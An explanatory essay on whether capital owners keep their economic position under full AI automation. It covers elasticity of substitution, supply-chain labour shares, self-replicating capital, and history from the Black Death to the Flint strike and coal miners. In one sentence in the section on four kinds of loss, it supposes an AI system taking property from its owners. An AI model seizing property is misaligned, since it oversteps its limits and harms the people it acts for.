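# How capital owners could lose their economic position when AI replaces human labour

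## Capital, labour and the dispute over who gains when AI replaces workers

Economists divide the inputs to production into labour and capital. Labour is human mental and physical work, including repairing machines, managing firms and guarding property. Capital is everything else used in production, such as land, machines, buildings, software and data centres. The term also covers the shares, bonds and deeds that give people a claim on those things. All income in an economy goes to people either for their work or for what they own, and the second part is called the capital share.

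A capital owner is a person or family whose income and influence come mainly from owning capital. A nurse with a pension fund owns some capital, but she would still have her wages without it, so she counts as a worker.

Factories, farms and ships have always needed workers, and that need gave workers a claim on the output. If AI systems and robots take over the work, many writers expect capital owners to end up with nearly everything. Others expect the owners to lose their economic position too, because new fortunes will outgrow theirs, because managers or AI systems will make the decisions, or because governments will take their property.

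Both camps usually have full automation in mind, the point at which machines can do every task that production needs, so that human work no longer limits it. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, sets two conditions for full automation: every good and service, or some close substitute, must be technically possible to automate, and capital must be abundant. People might still work under full automation, even at high wages, and can still play football matches for an audience. Demand for human work rules out full automation only if buyers keep insisting on the human version of something and spend a growing share of their money on it as machine-made goods get cheaper.

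Much of the dispute depends on three claims about the past: that capital has always needed people to operate it, to maintain it and to defend it.

Capital has depended on workers to operate, maintain and defend it. *The benevolence of the butcher*, an essay on the economics of AI, argues that capital may multiply one worker's output a thousandfold, but that output is still zero if there are no workers. Machines also wear out, and people have to repair them. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, observes that more capital has historically required proportionally more labour to "maintain, operate, and coordinate the machines". Defence depends on what economists call guard labour, the work of police, soldiers, security staff and supervisors who protect property and enforce rules. *From Mutual Dependence to Obsolescence*, on the commentary site Singularity Weblog, points out that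 soldiers are workers too, and that regimes which stopped paying them often fell.

AI could replace the workers who operate, repair or guard property without replacing all three groups. A port might run without dockers and still depend on human electricians, and a port that repaired itself might still depend on human police. The three groups also have different leverage over owners. Operators who walk out stop production the same day, while a walkout by repairers only starts a slow decay. Guards can hand the property to somebody else, which neither operators nor repairers can do.

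### Complements and substitutes

Whether owners as a group gain from having more capital depends on how easily firms can replace labour with capital. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond by using 20% more equipment per worker, σ is roughly 2. When σ is above one, capital and labour are called gross substitutes, and more capital raises capital's share of income. When σ is below one, they are called gross complements, and more capital lowers that share.

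The standard way to write this down is the constant-elasticity production function:

Y = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, and a is the weight on capital. To get from output to incomes, economists assume competitive markets, in which each input earns its marginal product: the extra output that one more unit of it brings. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* works through the same rule for wages. Under that assumption the capital share is

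aK^ρ / [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]

In an example with a capital weight of 1/3 and one unit each of capital and labour, the capital share starts at 33%. Capital then grows 16-fold while labour stays fixed.

With σ = 2, ρ is 1/2 and 16^(1/2) = 4, so capital's term becomes 4/3 against labour's 2/3 and the capital share rises to 67%. With σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and 16^(−1) = 1/16, so capital's term shrinks to 1/48 against labour's 32/48 and the capital share falls to 1/33, or about 3%. At σ = 1, the boundary case, the capital share does not change.

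| After capital grows 16-fold | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | 1.5 times | 2.5 times | 4 times |
| Total wages | 2.1 times | 2.5 times | 2 times |
| Total income of owners | 0.13 times | 2.5 times | 8 times |
| Return on each unit of capital | 0.008 times | 0.16 times | 0.5 times |
| Capital share | 3% | 33% | 67% |

Workers' wages roughly double at both extremes, but capital owners' income grows eightfold at σ = 2 and falls by 87% at σ = 0.5. The owners lose income in the second case because they have built too many machines for the available workers, even though nobody has taken anything from them. Trammell and Patel compare this to people who own the oases in a desert. Any one of them gains by digging another well, but if they all dig, water becomes so cheap that their combined income falls.

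Most of the evidence suggests that capital and labour have been complements in the past. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, covering 1961 to 2017, which found robustly that capital does not substitute easily for labour, at least in the United States. The capital share in developed countries has also stayed between 20% and 40% for a very long time, although it has lately reached 44% in one measure of American business. Inventors have mostly worked on saving labour, which makes sense if labour is the scarce input. By contrast, the French economist Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that capital has long been a good substitute for labour, so accumulation by the rich reinforces itself. Few economists accepted this as an account of the past, but whether it could describe the future is a separate question.

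### The forecast that owners win

Rudolf Laine, writing as L Rudolf L (2024), published an influential version of the forecast in December 2024, *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do the full range of human mental work.) He begins by arguing that money today buys factories much more easily than talent. Buyers struggle to judge talent unless they have some themselves, talent is scarce, and the best people often care more about a mission than about pay. In his account, AI removes these obstacles. Once somebody has identified an AI that excels at research, anyone with enough computing power can run copies of it for far less than a human salary, without having to offer interesting work as well.

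Once AI can replace workers, money buys results more effectively than before, and people without money lose their main source of bargaining power, their labour. Laine doesn't expect politics to correct this. He cites *The Great Leveler*, a history of inequality which concludes that all the large reductions of the past came from total war, revolution, state collapse or pandemics. He therefore thinks the people who hold significant capital when AI takes over the work will have a "permanent advantage", because talented people without money will no longer be able to outcompete them.

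*It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a reply by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, simplifies the mechanism further. If everybody has equally good AI investment advice, everybody earns the same return, so the ranking of people by wealth stops changing.

Trammell and Patel, writing a year later, expect something worse than a freeze. Under full automation, an extra robot no longer needs an extra worker, so capital can keep growing without its return collapsing, and capital's share of income rises to 100%. In the production function, with an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) of 2 and labour fixed, the capital share rises from 33% to 89% when capital grows 256-fold (eight doublings), and to 99% when it grows 65,536-fold (sixteen doublings).

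If everyone saved at the same rate, earned the same return, paid the same tax rate and suffered no shocks, inequality would settle at some very high level. Trammell and Patel doubt the first two conditions. The rich have tended to save more, and they can get into private investments that small savers can't, including most of the young AI firms. With these differences, inequality would keep growing until those who started richest, saved most and invested for the longest term, or their heirs, owned almost everything. Trammell and Patel see a global and highly progressive tax on capital as essentially the only way to stop this.

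Only some of the people who own assets win in this forecast. The wealthiest 1% of American households hold 54% of the public stocks that households own, and the poorest half hold 1%. The assets of the poorer half are often in a cheap house, which isn't used to make robots, chips or energy.

Other economists have reached the same conclusion with different models. In a model by the Yale economist Restrepo (2025), computers eventually do all the work that growth depends on. Wages settle at the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) also predicts that capital's share will approach 100%.

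Albrecht objects that capital's share of income can rise much more easily than it can reach 100%. For accumulation to eliminate labour's share, capital has to grow without limit. This can happen only if the return on each additional machine stays above what investors require, however large the capital stock becomes. Investors require enough to cover depreciation plus compensation for waiting, which he puts at 3% to 5% a year.

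The worked example shows how much the outcome depends on depreciation. Suppose a unit of capital costs one year's initial output. At σ = 2, the return then starts at 33% a year and falls towards a floor of 11%. If machines lose 5% of their value a year and savers want a 3% return, capital must earn at least 8% for accumulation to continue. The return never falls that low, so the capital share goes to one. But Albrecht thinks AI hardware could lose 30% of its value a year, mostly because newer hardware makes it obsolete. Capital would then have to earn 33%, and accumulation would stop at about the initial level of capital.

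This is a real gap in the argument, though perhaps not a fatal one. The progress that makes old machines obsolete also makes new ones more productive, which raises the floor too. Trammell and Patel expect interest rates under full automation to be many times higher than 5%, and if they are right, the hurdle may not bind. Nobody has a good estimate of what capital would earn in an economy that didn't need workers. In any case, the capital share in Albrecht's own middle scenario rises to 50%, 60% or even 70% and stays there, which would still be an enormous gain for owners as a group.

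The forecast's more fragile assumption is that courts, registries and police, or their successors, will keep treating today's property titles as binding while growth transforms the economy. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz lists this among the assumptions Trammell and Patel take for granted, along with humans remaining the main holders of capital and keeping control of their own investment decisions. He says that if all of this holds, the conclusion follows from basic maths.

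Several writers doubt that capital owners would keep their economic position if AI replaced human labour. Beren Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, expects the owners' share to shrink even in a peaceful, growing economy. Jan Kulveit (2026), in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Zvi quotes, think economists have assumed without argument that human property law will survive after humans lose power.

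Laine's essay is also in tension with itself, because its central worry, that institutions will lose their reason to care about people who are no longer useful, applies to owners too. In *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, Borretti asks what purpose owners would serve when machines do the work and the state enforces the rules. He notes that the old aristocracy supplied the army's officers, but machines can both plan and fight wars.

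### Four kinds of loss

A capital share of one means that all income goes to the owners of capital. It doesn't determine who those owners will be, who will direct the capital, or how much of the income a government will let them keep. Today's owners could therefore lose in any of four ways, even if the forecast proves entirely correct.

Capital owners could end up with a smaller share of the world's wealth even if they grow richer. If a family's fortune grows tenfold while the world's wealth grows a hundredfold, the family's share falls by nine tenths. Dilution is a loss of share like this one, in which nobody takes anything from the owner. Beren thinks most humans could live in great abundance while their share of the economy shrinks towards zero. That might not bother someone who wants comfort, but it would matter a good deal to someone who wants to sway elections or outbid rivals for the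 best beach in the world.

Capital owners can also lose control of a firm while keeping their stock and dividends, if other people or AI systems decide what the firm does. Savers who own companies through a pension fund are already close to this position, because a long chain of intermediaries leaves them with almost no say over any particular business.

Owners can also lose legal title, which means the property passes to somebody else. This is expropriation if it happens without the owner's consent and without full payment. The taker is usually a government, but it could be a rival, an invader or, in some scenarios, an AI system. Payment matters because an owner who receives the full price keeps their wealth despite losing the asset.

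Finally, owners could lose income in absolute terms, even if they keep legal ownership of their capital. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* considers a tax on capital income that approaches 100%, with the revenue shared equally. Under that policy, a narrow group still owns all the capital, but its members receive the same as everyone else. Owners could also lose income without any state involvement. In the σ = 0.5 column of the table, they keep every machine but lose most of their income because they build too many.

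## Has capital ever run and repaired itself without people?

Some capital already seems to run without workers. A hydroelectric dam can generate power all night with nobody in the building, and sheep produce lambs whether or not a shepherd is watching. If assets like these need no human work, full automation would only extend an old pattern. History should then offer some evidence about what happens to people who own property that runs and maintains itself.

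To count as running and repairing itself without people, capital would have to earn its owner a continuing income and replace whatever wears out or dies, with no human work on site or at any of its suppliers. Nothing has yet met all these conditions, though several things have met some of them.

### Herds and forests

Living things are the kind of capital that comes closest to maintaining itself, because they heal and reproduce. Soay sheep on the Scottish islands of St Kilda have bred for generations without shepherds, but nobody makes a living from their wool or meat. To earn income from a flock, people have to gather, shear and slaughter the animals. Centuries of breeding for income have also made sheep less able to cope alone. Soay sheep shed their fleeces naturally, while a modern Merino keeps growing wool until somebody removes it. A Merino called Shrek, caught by New Zealand farmers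 in 2004 after he had avoided shearing for six years, had a fleece weighing about 27 kilograms.

A forest is a better example of capital that runs itself, because a stand of spruce grows more wood every year without any help. The owner can collect the gain by selling the land before any trees are cut. But the buyer pays for the extra wood because loggers, drivers and sawmill workers will eventually turn it into planks. Some owners instead leave the trees standing and sell carbon credits. They don't need loggers, but somebody still has to survey the forest and audit the carbon claims.

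Natural growth is an exception to the claim that people have always had to maintain capital. But it never let owners as a group do without workers, partly because the available land limits how much herds and forests can grow.

### Mills, looms, dams and robot factories

Water mills replaced the muscle that turned the millstones, but a miller still had to feed in the grain, and somebody regularly had to lift the stones and recut the grooves by hand when they went blunt. In the 1780s the American inventor Oliver Evans built a flour mill in Delaware in which water-driven elevators and conveyors also moved the grain between floors. This eliminated most of the carrying, but people still had to do the repairs.

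Aristotle wrote in the *Politics* that masters would have no need of slaves if shuttles could weave by themselves. Sakichi Toyoda's Type G loom of 1924 could nearly weave by itself. It changed its own shuttles without slowing down and stopped automatically when a thread broke, so one weaver could look after dozens of looms. The stop was useful only because a weaver was there to fix the thread. Other people grew the cotton, spun the yarn and built the loom.

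A hydroelectric plant needs much less attention because the river supplies its water. Utilities have operated some small plants without resident staff since around the 1920s, using remote controls and visiting crews. Most of the human work comes before the plant opens. About 21,000 people worked on the Hoover Dam, for example. Once open, a plant can run for years with little care, so people can easily underestimate how much it needs. At the Sayano-Shushenskaya dam in Siberia in 2009, worn bolts holding down a turbine cover gave way, and the flood that followed killed 75 people.

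"Lights-out" factories can run in the dark because nobody works on the production floor. The Japanese company FANUC has used robots to build other robots since 2001, in a plant that can reportedly run unsupervised for up to 30 days. This is probably the closest industry has come to machines that run and replicate themselves without people. But people still design the robots, repair the line when it fails, and staff the foundries, chip plants and power stations that supply it.

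In all these cases, the owners removed workers from one part of the process but still depended on workers elsewhere, or on work that people had done years earlier. They could build more mills or robots whenever it was profitable, but they couldn't manufacture more workers. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calls this the "critical brake" on physical production, a limit that remains however cheap machines become.

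### Enslaved people as capital

Slavery is the hard case because the law treated enslaved people as property. On paper, a plantation in the American South before the Civil War was therefore capital that operated, repaired and reproduced itself. Owners could buy, sell, inherit and mortgage human beings. In 1860 they held nearly four million people, with a market value of roughly $3 billion, more than the country's railways and factories combined. Enslaved people ran the plantations and mended the tools, fences and buildings. Congress banned the import of slaves from 1808, but the enslaved population more than tripled between 1810 and 1860, almost entirely through births.

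If capital means anything the law lets somebody own, then enslaved people were capital, and the claim that capital has always needed labour is false. But if labour means human work, whoever owns the worker, the claim holds, because enslaved people did the work. The slaveholder's capital was a legal title to somebody else's labour. Emancipation cancelled these titles at enormous cost to the owners, but the people who were freed could still pick cotton.

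Slavery shows that owners can need workers without having to share the proceeds with them. Slaveholders depended completely on human work and paid no wages for most of it. They had to provide food, clothing and shelter, and they paid overseers and patrols to stop people from escaping. Enslaved people had some leverage, since they could work slowly, break tools, run away or occasionally revolt, and some rulers relied on slave soldiers. But this leverage rarely won them much of what they produced. Being needed gives workers bargaining power only if they can withhold their work without suffering something worse.

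The law would treat AI systems and robots much as it treated enslaved people, as property that does the work, and their owners would pay for upkeep instead of wages. Slavery is a precedent for that arrangement, but not for production without human work, because enslaved people did the work.

### Tracing wages down the supply chain

An unstaffed factory pays no wages, so its accounts make it look independent of labour. The network-adjusted labour share corrects for this. It adds up the wages that firms pay at every step of a product's supply chain, including the steps that produce the machines, and divides the total by the product's price. The remainder is the network-adjusted capital share. For a product j, the labour share is

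λ_j = w_j + Σ_i a_ij λ_i

Here w_j is what the final producer pays in wages per dollar of sales, and a_ij is what it pays supplier i per dollar of sales, including the cost of replacing worn-out equipment. Each supplier's λ depends on the λs of its own suppliers, so an economist has to solve the equations for all industries together.

Suppose machine makers spend 30 cents of every dollar of revenue on wages and 50 cents on parts from similar machine makers, and keep 20 cents as profit. If λ is the share of a machine's price that goes to wages, including the wages paid to make its parts, then λ = 0.3 + 0.5λ, which gives λ = 0.6. This 60% share is twice the 30% that appears in any single firm's accounts.

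Suppose a factory with no staff uses those machines to make $100 worth of shirts. The whole example is made up, including the wage shares for yarn and electricity.

| Where the $100 goes | Amount | Wage share, including suppliers | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| The factory's own workers | $0 | – | $0 |
| Yarn | $40 | 50% | $20 |
| Electricity | $10 | 30% | $3 |
| Replacing worn-out machines | $20 | 60% | $12 |
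| Profit | $30 | 0% | $0 |
| Total | $100 | | $35 |

The factory's own labour share is zero, but its network-adjusted labour share is 35%.

Trammell used this measure in a June 2026 podcast with Patel and Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago. Imas suggested that some things were already fully automated. Trammell replied that, once you look down the supply chain, "nothing has yet been completely automated". He said the network-adjusted capital share for computers and electronic products made in the United States had been very stable at around 50%, which means that about half of the price goes to workers somewhere in the supply chain.

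Labour's share of the whole economy is nowhere near zero, though economists dispute whether it has recently fallen from its historical level of 60% or more. The data company Haver Analytics reports a drop from 69% to 61% in American private nonfarm business between 2000 and 2022. Imas responds to such figures that statisticians have changed their accounting methods, and that labour's share hasn't fallen if you hold the methods constant.

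A high network-adjusted labour share is good evidence that production depends on people, but a low one doesn't prove that owners could do without them. If the shirt factory gained a monopoly and doubled its prices, wages would fall from 35% to 17.5% of the price, although the same people would be doing the same work. A plantation that paid almost no wages would have a labour share near zero, however many people worked there. An electrician who earns 0.1% of a port's revenue may be the only person who can restart the cranes.

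### What self-replicating capital would look like in the data

Self-replicating capital would require a group of industries that together make everything they use, with no human work at any step, rather than a single robot that can copy itself. The network-adjusted labour share of all their products would then be zero, but it would stay above zero if any of the industries still needed workers. If the machine makers in the example cut wages from 30 cents per dollar to 3 cents and kept the savings as profit, the labour share of a machine would fall from 60% to 6%. The labour share of a shirt would fall only from 35% to about 24%, because people would still be making yarn and electricity.

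Trammell expects the capital share of at least some goods to reach 100%, and considers this a qualitative change from all earlier automation. He doesn't think this determines capital's share of the whole economy. If people quickly get all the machine-made goods they want, the price of those goods could fall faster than their quantity rises, and most spending would go to things that only humans can provide.

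Self-replicating capital would also change how economies grow. If a group of robot factories built new robot factories worth 80% of its own value each year and lost 10% to wear, it would grow at 70% a year and, with continuous reinvestment, double in about twelve months. An invention that raised output by a tenth would permanently raise growth to 78%. Trammell and Patel therefore argue that self-replicating capital would have left a trace in economic history. Each improvement in technology could have raised the growth rate permanently, but the richest economies have grown at a roughly steady rate for centuries.

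Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimated how fast such a loop could run. He uses American input-output tables for 2017, which list what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and data on the equipment each industry holds. He replaces the workers with robots and computer chips, keeps all other technology fixed, and applies the mathematician John von Neumann's method for finding the fastest rate at which an economy can grow. In this model, physical output doubles roughly every year, or in well under two years with construction delays. If people consume half the output, it doubles every 20 months.

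People now consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and most investment replaces worn-out capital, because there aren't enough workers to staff many more factories. If the share of output going to new factories rose steeply and stayed high, that would be another sign that labour was no longer the constraint. Binder's calculation assumes full automation, so it can't show whether capital will ever run and repair itself without people, but it suggests that the effects would be easy to notice if that happened.

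*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) distinguishes machines that can reproduce themselves from a machine economy whose own income generates enough saving to pay for maintaining and advancing automation. Robots might be able to build their own replacements, but there might not be enough money to fund this if their owners spent the income on consumption instead of saving it.

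### What still needs people in late 2026

Software has come closest to running and repairing itself without people. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*). The lab also found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. By late November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement, by which he meant AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

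These statements are compatible because AI can do a large and growing part of the work while people remain involved in most of it. The 88% figure is the share of changes that involved a person, whether for thirty seconds or all day, so human hours per change could fall a long way before the percentage moved much. Still, even in the kind of work that current AI does best, only around one change in eight went through without a person.

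Physical work is much further behind. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in the world's factories in 2024, and most industrial robots repeat programmed motions. Newer systems can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. Robot bodies are no longer especially expensive. Binder prices the child-sized G1 humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree at about $13,500 and gives a reported target of $20,000 for Tesla's full-size Optimus. But robots still lack the competence to use those bodies unsupervised in an unfamiliar building. Binder describes today's AI agents as "endearingly clumsy" and says his attempts to automate his own job have failed.

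Data centres can run for long periods without repair. In 2018 Microsoft sealed 864 servers in a steel cylinder and sank it off Orkney. Over two years, the servers failed at about an eighth of the rate of comparable machines on land, probably partly because the cylinder was filled with nitrogen and nobody was there to bump into them. But nobody could replace the servers that did fail, so the cylinder was bound to lose capacity over time.

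Large AI clusters break down often. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on one of its language models, records 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on about 16,000 chips, or roughly one every three hours. Meta attributed 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Only three interruptions required significant intervention by staff, and software handled the rest. Operation was therefore largely automated, but restarting a job doesn't repair a broken chip. Replacement chips come from a supply chain that depends on many workers. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, had more than 80,000 employees in 2024.

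Capital owners might come to depend on workers even more before they stop needing them. Binder simulates a build-out that starts when AI can do all human cognitive work, in which investors bid up the price of machinery and construction labour. He thinks more people might take factory jobs during the boom. Electricity generation in the simulation takes about four years to double, and during that time the owners of the new machines would urgently need electricians and builders.

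### Would human labour keep its value?

Many people conclude from this history that labour will stay valuable even after AGI. Machines have taken over almost all the tasks that people did in 1800, and workers still receive more than half of all income. When a product gets cheaper, customers can spend more on other things, and people find work making those. Imas uses the example of David Ricardo, the English economist who came to fear that machines would leave workers unemployed. The jobs Ricardo worried about disappeared, yet the share of prime-age Americans in work in 2026 was the highest on record apart from 2000.

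The argument also relies on comparative advantage, the principle that you can gain by hiring somebody who is worse than you at everything. Suppose a machine can write 20 reports or pack 10 boxes in an hour, while a person can write one report or pack five boxes. Each box the machine packs reduces its output by two reports, while each box the person packs reduces theirs by only a fifth of a report. So the owner gains by leaving the machine to write and paying the person to pack.

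This shows that human work has some value, but not that anyone could live on the pay. An hour of the person's packing saves half an hour of machine time. If machine time is scarce and costs $100 an hour, the person can earn up to $50. If it costs $1 an hour, they can earn at most 50 cents. Owners can build more machines until machine time gets cheaper. If one of Binder's $30,000 robots replaced a worker who cost $30 an hour, it would pay for itself in six weeks of continuous work. Spread over five years of such work, its price comes to about 70 cents an hour, before electricity, computing and repairs. Competition from other people never pushed wages this low, because people need food and housing and take about twenty years to grow up.

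Even 50 cents may be too optimistic. A production line designed around machine speeds could lose money by including an unpaid worker who slowed down the rest of the line or made more mistakes than the machines.

A better defence of labour is that some tasks may resist automation. Jones and Tonetti model an economy in which tasks are poor substitutes for one another, so the slowest "weak links" hold back the rest. Even when machines do most tasks, the tasks left to people limit output, and growth accelerates very slowly. In that world workers would be scarce and possibly very well paid. Binder replies that people who lose their old jobs can move to the tasks that remain. If humans still have to do one task in 20, production can grow 20-fold before it runs short of workers, and he expects machines to have learned the last tasks by then. The 20-fold figure assumes that anyone can do the remaining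 work, which seems doubtful if that work is surgery or the repair of chip-making equipment. But this mostly affects how long the bottleneck protects workers before machines learn the remaining tasks.

Imas himself puts more weight on what he calls the relational sector, goods and services that people value partly because a human is involved. This could include jobs outside the performing arts. A doctor's job might survive if machines did everything except deliver the diagnosis and support the patient, provided that patients would pay extra for a human to do those things. In one of his experiments, people were willing to pay much more for a unique art print by a person than for one by AI. When buyers were told that there would be 500 copies, they would pay much less for the human print but the same amount for the AI print. This suggests that the preference for human work is real but may depend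 on a personal connection that doesn't scale.

Trammell replies that people have kept inventing new kinds of things to buy. A Mongolian economist of the distant past might have predicted that people would get their fill of horses, yurts and yogurt, and then spend all their extra money on singers, but the share they spend on singers has remained negligible. He expects the same to happen again, though he admits it could go either way. Imas says economists lack the data to settle it, because nobody has measured how much people would pay to keep humans in most jobs.

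Trammell's history seems a better guide than a single experiment with art prints, but the disagreement matters more for wages than for whether owners depend on workers. If Imas is right, workers could keep a large share of income by teaching, performing and caring for people. Even then, owners would no longer need them to run the power stations or repair the robots.

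## What strikes and machine-breaking won from owners

An idle factory earns nothing, but its owner still has to pay interest, rent and insurance. Workers who can keep it idle can therefore demand part of what the owner would lose. It makes sense for the owner to pay them up to roughly the daily loss multiplied by the number of days needed to find and train replacements.

Suppose a coal mine loses £1,000 for every day it is shut, and it can't run without the ten men who operate the lift. If training replacements takes 30 days, a strike by the ten men could lose the owner £30,000, or £3,000 for each striker. If the owner could replace them within a day, they could get at most £100 each. The most each striker could get would also be £100 if replacements took 30 days but 300 men had to walk out to shut the mine.

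Striking workers rarely win the largest possible settlement. They need wages to buy food, so owners can often wait for them to give up, and an owner with a stockpile of coal loses less each day of the strike. Some owners also refuse a cheap settlement because they think it would encourage further demands.

Under full automation, owners could replace any striking worker immediately. *The benevolence of the butcher* calls strikes pointless in such an economy because withdrawing labour that nobody wants puts no pressure on owners.

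### Wages after the Black Death

The plague reached England in 1348 and killed between 45% and 65% of the population. It left the fields and mills intact, so landowners had far more land than people to work it. Ploughmen could seek higher pay without organising a strike, by leaving for another village where the lord was just as short of workers.

On 18 June 1349, during the Black Death, the English king's council ordered the able-bodied to work at 1346 wages. Parliament passed a more detailed law, *The Statute of Labourers, 1351*, in February 1351. People who refused to work on these terms could go to prison. The laws also imposed annual contracts and restricted workers' movement, but Bailey (2025) points out in *The implementation of national labour legislation in England after the Black Death* that they soon failed.

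Landowners as a group gained from low wages, but any landowner with an unharvested field gained by quietly paying more. Historians have usually held that employers of every kind supported the wage laws, but Bailey finds this hard to reconcile with the laws' failure. By the fifteenth century, real farm wages averaged about 64% more than before the plague, and land rents had fallen. Wages began to rise only in the 1370s, so the laws may have delayed the increase by twenty years.

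Labour scarcity didn't always help workers this much. In the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, landlords in large parts of eastern Europe responded to shortages by tying peasants to the land. English workers gained because they could leave and their lords couldn't stop one another from hiring them.

### Breaking the machines

The Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machinery between 1811 and 1816. The first were stocking knitters in Nottinghamshire, and many were angrier about low piece rates and shoddy goods than about the machines themselves. Breaking a knitting frame reduced the owner's output, as a strike did, and strikebreakers couldn't use the broken frame. The historian Eric Hobsbawm called this "collective bargaining by riot".

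Some employers raised pay for a while. But Parliament made frame-breaking a capital offence in 1812, and the authorities hanged 17 men at York the following January. The Yorkshire croppers, who finished woollen cloth by hand and were fighting to save the trade itself, lost it to machines within a generation.

Farm labourers attacked threshing machines on a much larger scale in the Swing riots, named after the fictional Captain Swing who signed their threatening letters. Threshing, which separates grain from its husks, had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income. A horse-powered machine let each worker thresh about five times as much as by hand, and a water-powered one about ten times as much. The riots began in Kent in August 1830 and spread to 45 counties, with more than 3,000 incidents. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone. The courts passed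 252 death sentences but carried out only a small fraction of them.

Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether threshing machines caused the riots. They searched newspapers and farm surveys for records of the machines in 9,674 parishes. The chance of a riot was 13.6% in parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1% in parishes with at least one. This comparison could mislead if farmers avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, so they also compared parishes by soil type, which affected where farmers bought machines but had no connection with earlier unrest. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with heavy soil had fewer machines and fewer riots.

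By this method, each additional recorded machine led to about 6.5 more riots. The true number per machine was probably much lower, because most machines went unrecorded. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, only 36 of which had appeared in an advertisement mentioning one. Still, the soil evidence makes it unlikely that the link between machines and riots was a coincidence.

Labourers rioted less where they could look for work elsewhere. The link between machines and riots was only a third as strong in parishes near manufacturing towns as in remote ones. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land, on which labourers used to keep a cow or a few sheep.

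The riots seem to have slowed mechanisation. In *Captain Swing*, Hobsbawm and George Rudé judged this the most effective machine-breaking movement of the century, because threshing machines didn't return on the old scale. A discussion-paper version of Caprettini and Voth's study, *Rage Against the Machines*, also reported that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the affected areas. That result deserves less weight because the published article omits it.

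Unlike striking, sabotage would still be possible under full automation, because people can do it after losing their jobs. A labourer nobody would hire could burn a hayrick, and an unemployed driver could damage a robot taxi. Whether sabotage would win them anything depends on how well owners can protect their property.

### The Flint sit-down strike

On 30 December 1936, car workers in Flint, Michigan, sat down inside two General Motors body plants and refused to leave. Their union, the United Auto Workers, was young and had signed up only a minority of GM's workforce. A minority was enough because one of the plants held dies for stamping the bodies of several GM brands, and the company had few duplicates elsewhere.

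The sit-down also kept GM from bringing in replacements, because the strikers were sitting beside the machines. Removing them by force would have risked damaging the machines. A judge ordered the strikers out, but the union discovered that he owned more than $200,000 of GM stock, and Michigan's governor declined to have troops evict them.

At most a few thousand people were inside the plants, but the stoppage idled well over 100,000 GM workers. GM's output fell from roughly 50,000 cars a week in December to almost none in early February. On 11 February 1937, after 44 days, GM agreed to recognise the union as the bargaining agent for its members. It also raised pay by about 5%. The union grew from some 30,000 members before the strike to about 500,000 within a year.

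The strikers then handed back the plants, some of the most valuable capital in America, which they had occupied for six weeks to demand a contract. In 1939 the Supreme Court ruled that companies could dismiss sit-down strikers, which made the tactic much riskier.

### Coal miners and oil workers

Coal gave workers the power to stop a whole economy. Mitchell (2009), in *Carbon democracy*, traces this power to the route coal took. By the late nineteenth century, most of an industrial country's energy passed through a few mines, railways and ports, each of which needed many workers. A strike at any of these points could shut factories hundreds of miles away. Miners also worked in pairs deep underground, with little supervision, and were used to making their own decisions. Between 1881 and 1905, American coal miners went on strike at about three times the average rate for major industries.

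In March 1890 about 260,000 people in the coalfields of England and Wales stopped work, and northern manufacturers nearly ran out of fuel. In 1914 a massacre of striking miners at Ludlow, Colorado, caused a political crisis. The Rockefeller family, which owned the mines, then hired Mackenzie King, a former Canadian labour minister, to find a better way of managing workers. King warned in 1918 that a shutdown of coal and railways could paralyse a nation more effectively than a wartime blockade. He later became Canada's prime minister and the architect of its welfare state. Mitchell argues that fear of such shutdowns helped push large industrial owners into accepting welfare programmes and votes for all.

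But the miners often lost. Before Britain's General Strike of 1926, the government spent months stockpiling coal. The other unions gave up after nine days, but the miners held out until the autumn, then went back to work for longer hours and lower pay.

After the Second World War, American planners helped shift western Europe from coal to oil, partly to weaken the miners. Underground pressure brings oil to the surface, so producing the same amount of energy takes fewer workers, and they work above ground where managers can watch them. Pumps and pipelines replace railwaymen. In the 1940s, an official in Lebanon complained that one cotton mill in Tripoli employed four times as many people as the city's oil terminal and refinery, which handled two million tons of oil a year.

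Owners who need few workers can still be vulnerable. By the same reasoning as for coal mines, a smaller group that can stop production should have more power per person. During the Iraqi uprising of 1948, oil workers shut down the K3 pumping station, which supplied fuel to other stations on the pipeline. They held it for two weeks, until the company surrounded the site with machine guns and cut off their food.

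More importantly, buyers could get oil from somewhere else. Producers exported 60% to 80% of all oil from the 1920s onwards, compared with about 15% of coal, and a tanker could change its destination at sea. Mitchell compares the coal network to a tree, where everything passes through one trunk, and the oil network to an electrical grid, which can route around a blockage.

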